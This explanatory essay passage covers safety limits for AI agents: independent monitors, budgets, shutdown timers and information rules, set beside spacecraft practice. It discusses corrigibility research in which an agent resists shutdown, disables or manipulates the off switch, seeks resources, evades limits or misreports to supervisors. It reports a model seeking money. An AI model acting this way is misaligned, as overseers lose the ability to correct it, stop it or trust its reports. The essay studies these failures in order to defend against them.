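Spirit's battery board worked because it didn't depend on the rover's software. Developers can arrange something similar for an agent, since its money, passwords and network access usually come from systems that other people control. Any of those systems can cut the agent off without its cooperation. Doshi and colleagues propose that separate software check every tool call before it runs.

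This independence is easy to lose by accident. An agent that has the administrator's password for the billing account can raise its own cap. A second AI model that checks the first may make the same mistakes. Doshi and colleagues argue that such checkers make safety more likely but can't guarantee it, because an attacker who keeps trying may need to succeed only once.

Curiosity's engineers had days to act, but an agent can spend thousands of dollars within minutes. Automatic limits therefore have to take effect before people decide what to do next, as in spacecraft safe mode.

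Requiring approval before every action would give people time, but they would soon stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The supervisor would see a dangerous request about once every five days, among 999 harmless ones. Dobbe cites a warning that human oversight can become "rubber stamping", with operators taking the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Leveson advises giving operators several ways to intervene, letting them act in small steps, and making mistakes visible while they are still reversible.

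### Testing an agent that keeps changing

JPL spent seven years preparing one planner for one rover. A general-purpose agent may write software and handle invoices on the same day, and a new model may replace it before a long test is finished. Leveson calls part of this problem the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical constraints, so designers can keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, considers generative AI the extreme case.

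Developers can still test the parts that stay the same. A spending cap or a list of permitted tools works the same way whichever model the agent uses, so years of experience with it would remain useful. Runtime monitors for agents have also done well in tests. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans before the robot carries them out and reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor for rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as checking a customer's identity before giving a refund. In the paper's tests, agents never broke the rules, but the tests covered only rules that somebody had written, so a missing rule would not have lowered the score.

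*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates runtime monitoring as the most practical approach but notes that its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. A limit like a drone's point of no return has to be predicted further ahead. The system in *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) is closer to an energy reserve. It estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and steps in if that probability falls below a set level. It learns these estimates from earlier runs, so they may be poor for unfamiliar jobs.

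Even supporters of system safety doubt that its methods will work for every kind of agent. Doshi and colleagues focus on agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. This is persuasive if "safe" means safe in every possible use, but a company that uses a general-purpose model for a single job can still limit what the model does in that job. Experience with rovers is more useful when the job is narrower.

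### Why a rover does not resist shutdown and an agent might

Spirit stayed on despite commands to shut down only because its software was waiting for a lock. Perseverance's planner can't resist shutdown either, because disabling the shutdown command is not among its options, even if doing so would let it do more work. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues similarly that, in general, an AI program can't choose a method outside the set of options it searches.

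A general-purpose agent has many more options, especially if it can write and run its own code. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write in *Corrigibility* that a simple agent is easy to stop with a button. The difficulty starts when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building another agent without one. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off.

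An agent could have a reason to resist being turned off even if it doesn't fear death. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so preventing that serves its goal. More computing power would help it play, so it also has a reason to take some. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) answers the common reassurance that people can always unplug a machine by arguing that a capable enough chess robot would foresee this and try to prevent it.

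In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalizes the argument and calls it "instrumental convergence". Survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so highly intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to seek both. Even a small goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there are 32.

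Suppose success is worth 100 points and an agent is 99 percent sure it has succeeded. If each check lets it find and fix half of the remaining errors, the first check raises its expected score by 0.5 points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. With no deduction for checking, the agent always gains by checking again, whereas a deduction of 0.1 points per check would make it stop after three. So an agent with a modest task may use its whole budget unless its own scoring deducts points for the resources it uses.

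Bostrom's argument is about agents far more intelligent than people, and it doesn't require them to have any goal beyond the assigned task. He allows that a less capable agent may find extra resources not worth the effort of getting them. But present-day agents already seek resources to a limited extent, as when Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a service.

### Attempts to remove the reason

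Designers could give an agent points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but Soares and colleagues show that the right number is hard to choose. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task and loses 1 point for blocking the button, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will press it.

| Points for shutting down | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|
| 20 | Blocking the button, which is worth 99 points on average instead of 92 |
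| 100 | Neither blocking the button nor causing somebody to press it |
| 150 | Causing somebody to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving |

With 100 points, the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to repair it or warn anyone if it breaks. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a good solution and knew of no design that met them all.

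*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests making the agent uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot can act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. In a simple version, the action either helps people by 10 units or harms them by 10, and the robot thinks it has a 60 percent chance of helping. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average, and turning itself off is worth nothing. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 6 units on average, because only helpful actions go ahead. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

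That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so it is better than acting at once only if e is below 40 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure that it will help, asking is better only if the person is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. With these payoffs, the robot benefits from deferring only to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to disable the switch unless the person never makes a mistake.

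Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent could wrongly decide that its supervisors shouldn't have one either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rework the original off-switch game in more formal terms, and both describe the same weakness in it when the robot is too certain and the person is irrational.

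*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent would have little reason to gather resources, and if it escaped human control, it would turn itself off. But to get work out of it, its owners would have to keep the off switch from it until the work was done. The agent might then do harm so that people would shut it down, which is the problem in the last row of the table.

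Other philosophers doubt that agents would have these motives. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and concludes that the odds of its choices promoting its own survival or gaining resources are no better than even. But developers don't choose goals at random. They give agents long tasks that need money and computing time, which gives the agents a reason to want more of both.

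These arguments don't establish how likely an agent is to resist, but they show why figures from rovers may be misleading. Suppose there are 20 ways around a spending limit, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of having been left open by mistake. A random fault that leads to one of them has a 1 percent chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all 20 has about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one open. Engineers therefore have to test limits against deliberate attempts to get around them as well as against accidents.

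Soares and colleagues go further and argue that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist but can't. They compare this to adding a cooling element to fix a toaster that burns bread. Dobbe takes nearly the opposite view and advises designers to expect the model to fail and to check the fail-safes around it. Dobbe's advice is more practical for today's agents because developers can build a spending cap now, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that a model won't resist. Soares and colleagues' objection becomes stronger as agents get better at finding gaps that their developers missed.

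### Why a small budget does not limit harm

A rover with a full battery can still drive into a hole, so JPL also limits what Perseverance's planner can do. An agent needs similar limits because the cost of an action is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For example, a command that deletes a company's customer records may cost less than a cent to run.

In the calendar example, the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the reason to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacked the system, and the user can't take the email back. The email cost almost nothing, so cutting the agent's budget from $100 to $1 would not have prevented it.

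Doshi and colleagues instead limit what the agent can do with each tool and each piece of information:

- The software blocks some actions outright, such as sending private details to people who weren't invited.
- It requires others, such as notifying everyone after moving a meeting.
- It allows safe, routine actions without asking.
- It asks the user about unclear or high-stakes actions, which keeps the number of requests small.

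They checked a model of this system with Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found ways for private information to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still move meetings and send notices. This shows that the rules are consistent with each other and strict enough in the model. They also have to work in real software, and each piece of information needs the right label, because the email still goes out if the medical appointment is labeled "public".

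An operator can also cap an agent's effects directly, for example at 20 emails, 50 changed records and two new servers. These caps limit the damage from many small mistakes but do little against a single serious one, so an irreversible action needs a ban, a backup or a person's approval.

### A $100 budget, worked through

Suppose a company gives an agent a $100 budget to test several versions of a program on rented servers. The company reserves $10 of this for cleaning up and writing a report, and $5 for errors in the cost estimates.

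| Limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| $85 spent | The agent starts no new work, saves its results, shuts down the servers and writes a report |
| $100 spent | A billing system that the agent can't change refuses all further charges |
| 4 hours | A separate clock tells the agent to stop and clean up |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | The clock cuts off the agent's passwords and network access |
| After any stop | A person reads the report and decides whether the agent may restart |

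The $5 is needed because a step that starts at $84.99 still has to finish. The company also has to make sure that no step costs more than $5, so that the last one doesn't use any of the $10 for cleaning up. If the agent overshot $85 by the same proportion as the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, it would spend $119 if nothing stopped it. The billing system would cut it off at $100, with the servers still running and no report written.

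A fixed $10 may also be the wrong amount. Five servers at $1 an hour each would use it up in two hours, even if the agent did nothing. A better rule would be to recalculate the cleanup cost before each step, as a drone recalculates the energy it needs to get home.

The billing system has to refuse charges before they happen. If it recorded each charge ten minutes late, an agent spending $830 a minute, like the one that ran up a $50,000 bill, would exceed its limit by $8,300. A prepaid balance that doesn't refill avoids this. If the agent gives work to other agents, their budgets have to come out of the same $85, since ten helpers with $100 each could spend $1,000. Ye and Tan's software applies this rule whenever one agent delegates to another, and their 50 trials produced no violations.

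| Failure | Does the design catch it? |
|---|---|
| The job costs more than expected | Yes, the agent stops at $85 and reports |
| The agent ignores the $85 limit | Partly, it stops at $100 but may leave a mess |
| A loop spends $830 a minute | Partly, it reaches $100 in seven seconds, probably too fast for a clean stop |
| A loop spends 1 cent a minute | Yes, the clock stops it after $2.40 instead of letting it run for six days |
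| The agent deletes customer records in its first minute | No |
| The agent emails private information | No |
| The agent pays with a card it finds in a file | No, the charges go to another account |
| The agent sets up a program that runs after it stops | Only if that program needs the agent's passwords, network access or money |
| The report is wrong and the supervisor approves a restart | No |

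Limiting the agent's access can prevent most of the failures that the design misses. The agent needs only a copy of the program and some test data, so it should have no access to customer records, email or payment cards. It also needs no internet connection except to the servers it rents. When it stops, the company can save the results and then delete the whole rented account, which removes anything left running. These measures suit a narrow job like this one. An agent that manages a company's email needs access to private messages, so the company has to rely more on rules about what the agent may send and to whom.

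The supervisor's approval is still a weak point because the agent writes the report. The company should attach to it the billing records and a log of the agent's actions, both from systems that the agent can't edit. Each restart should require a new, fixed budget, so that a supervisor who approves too readily risks only another $100.
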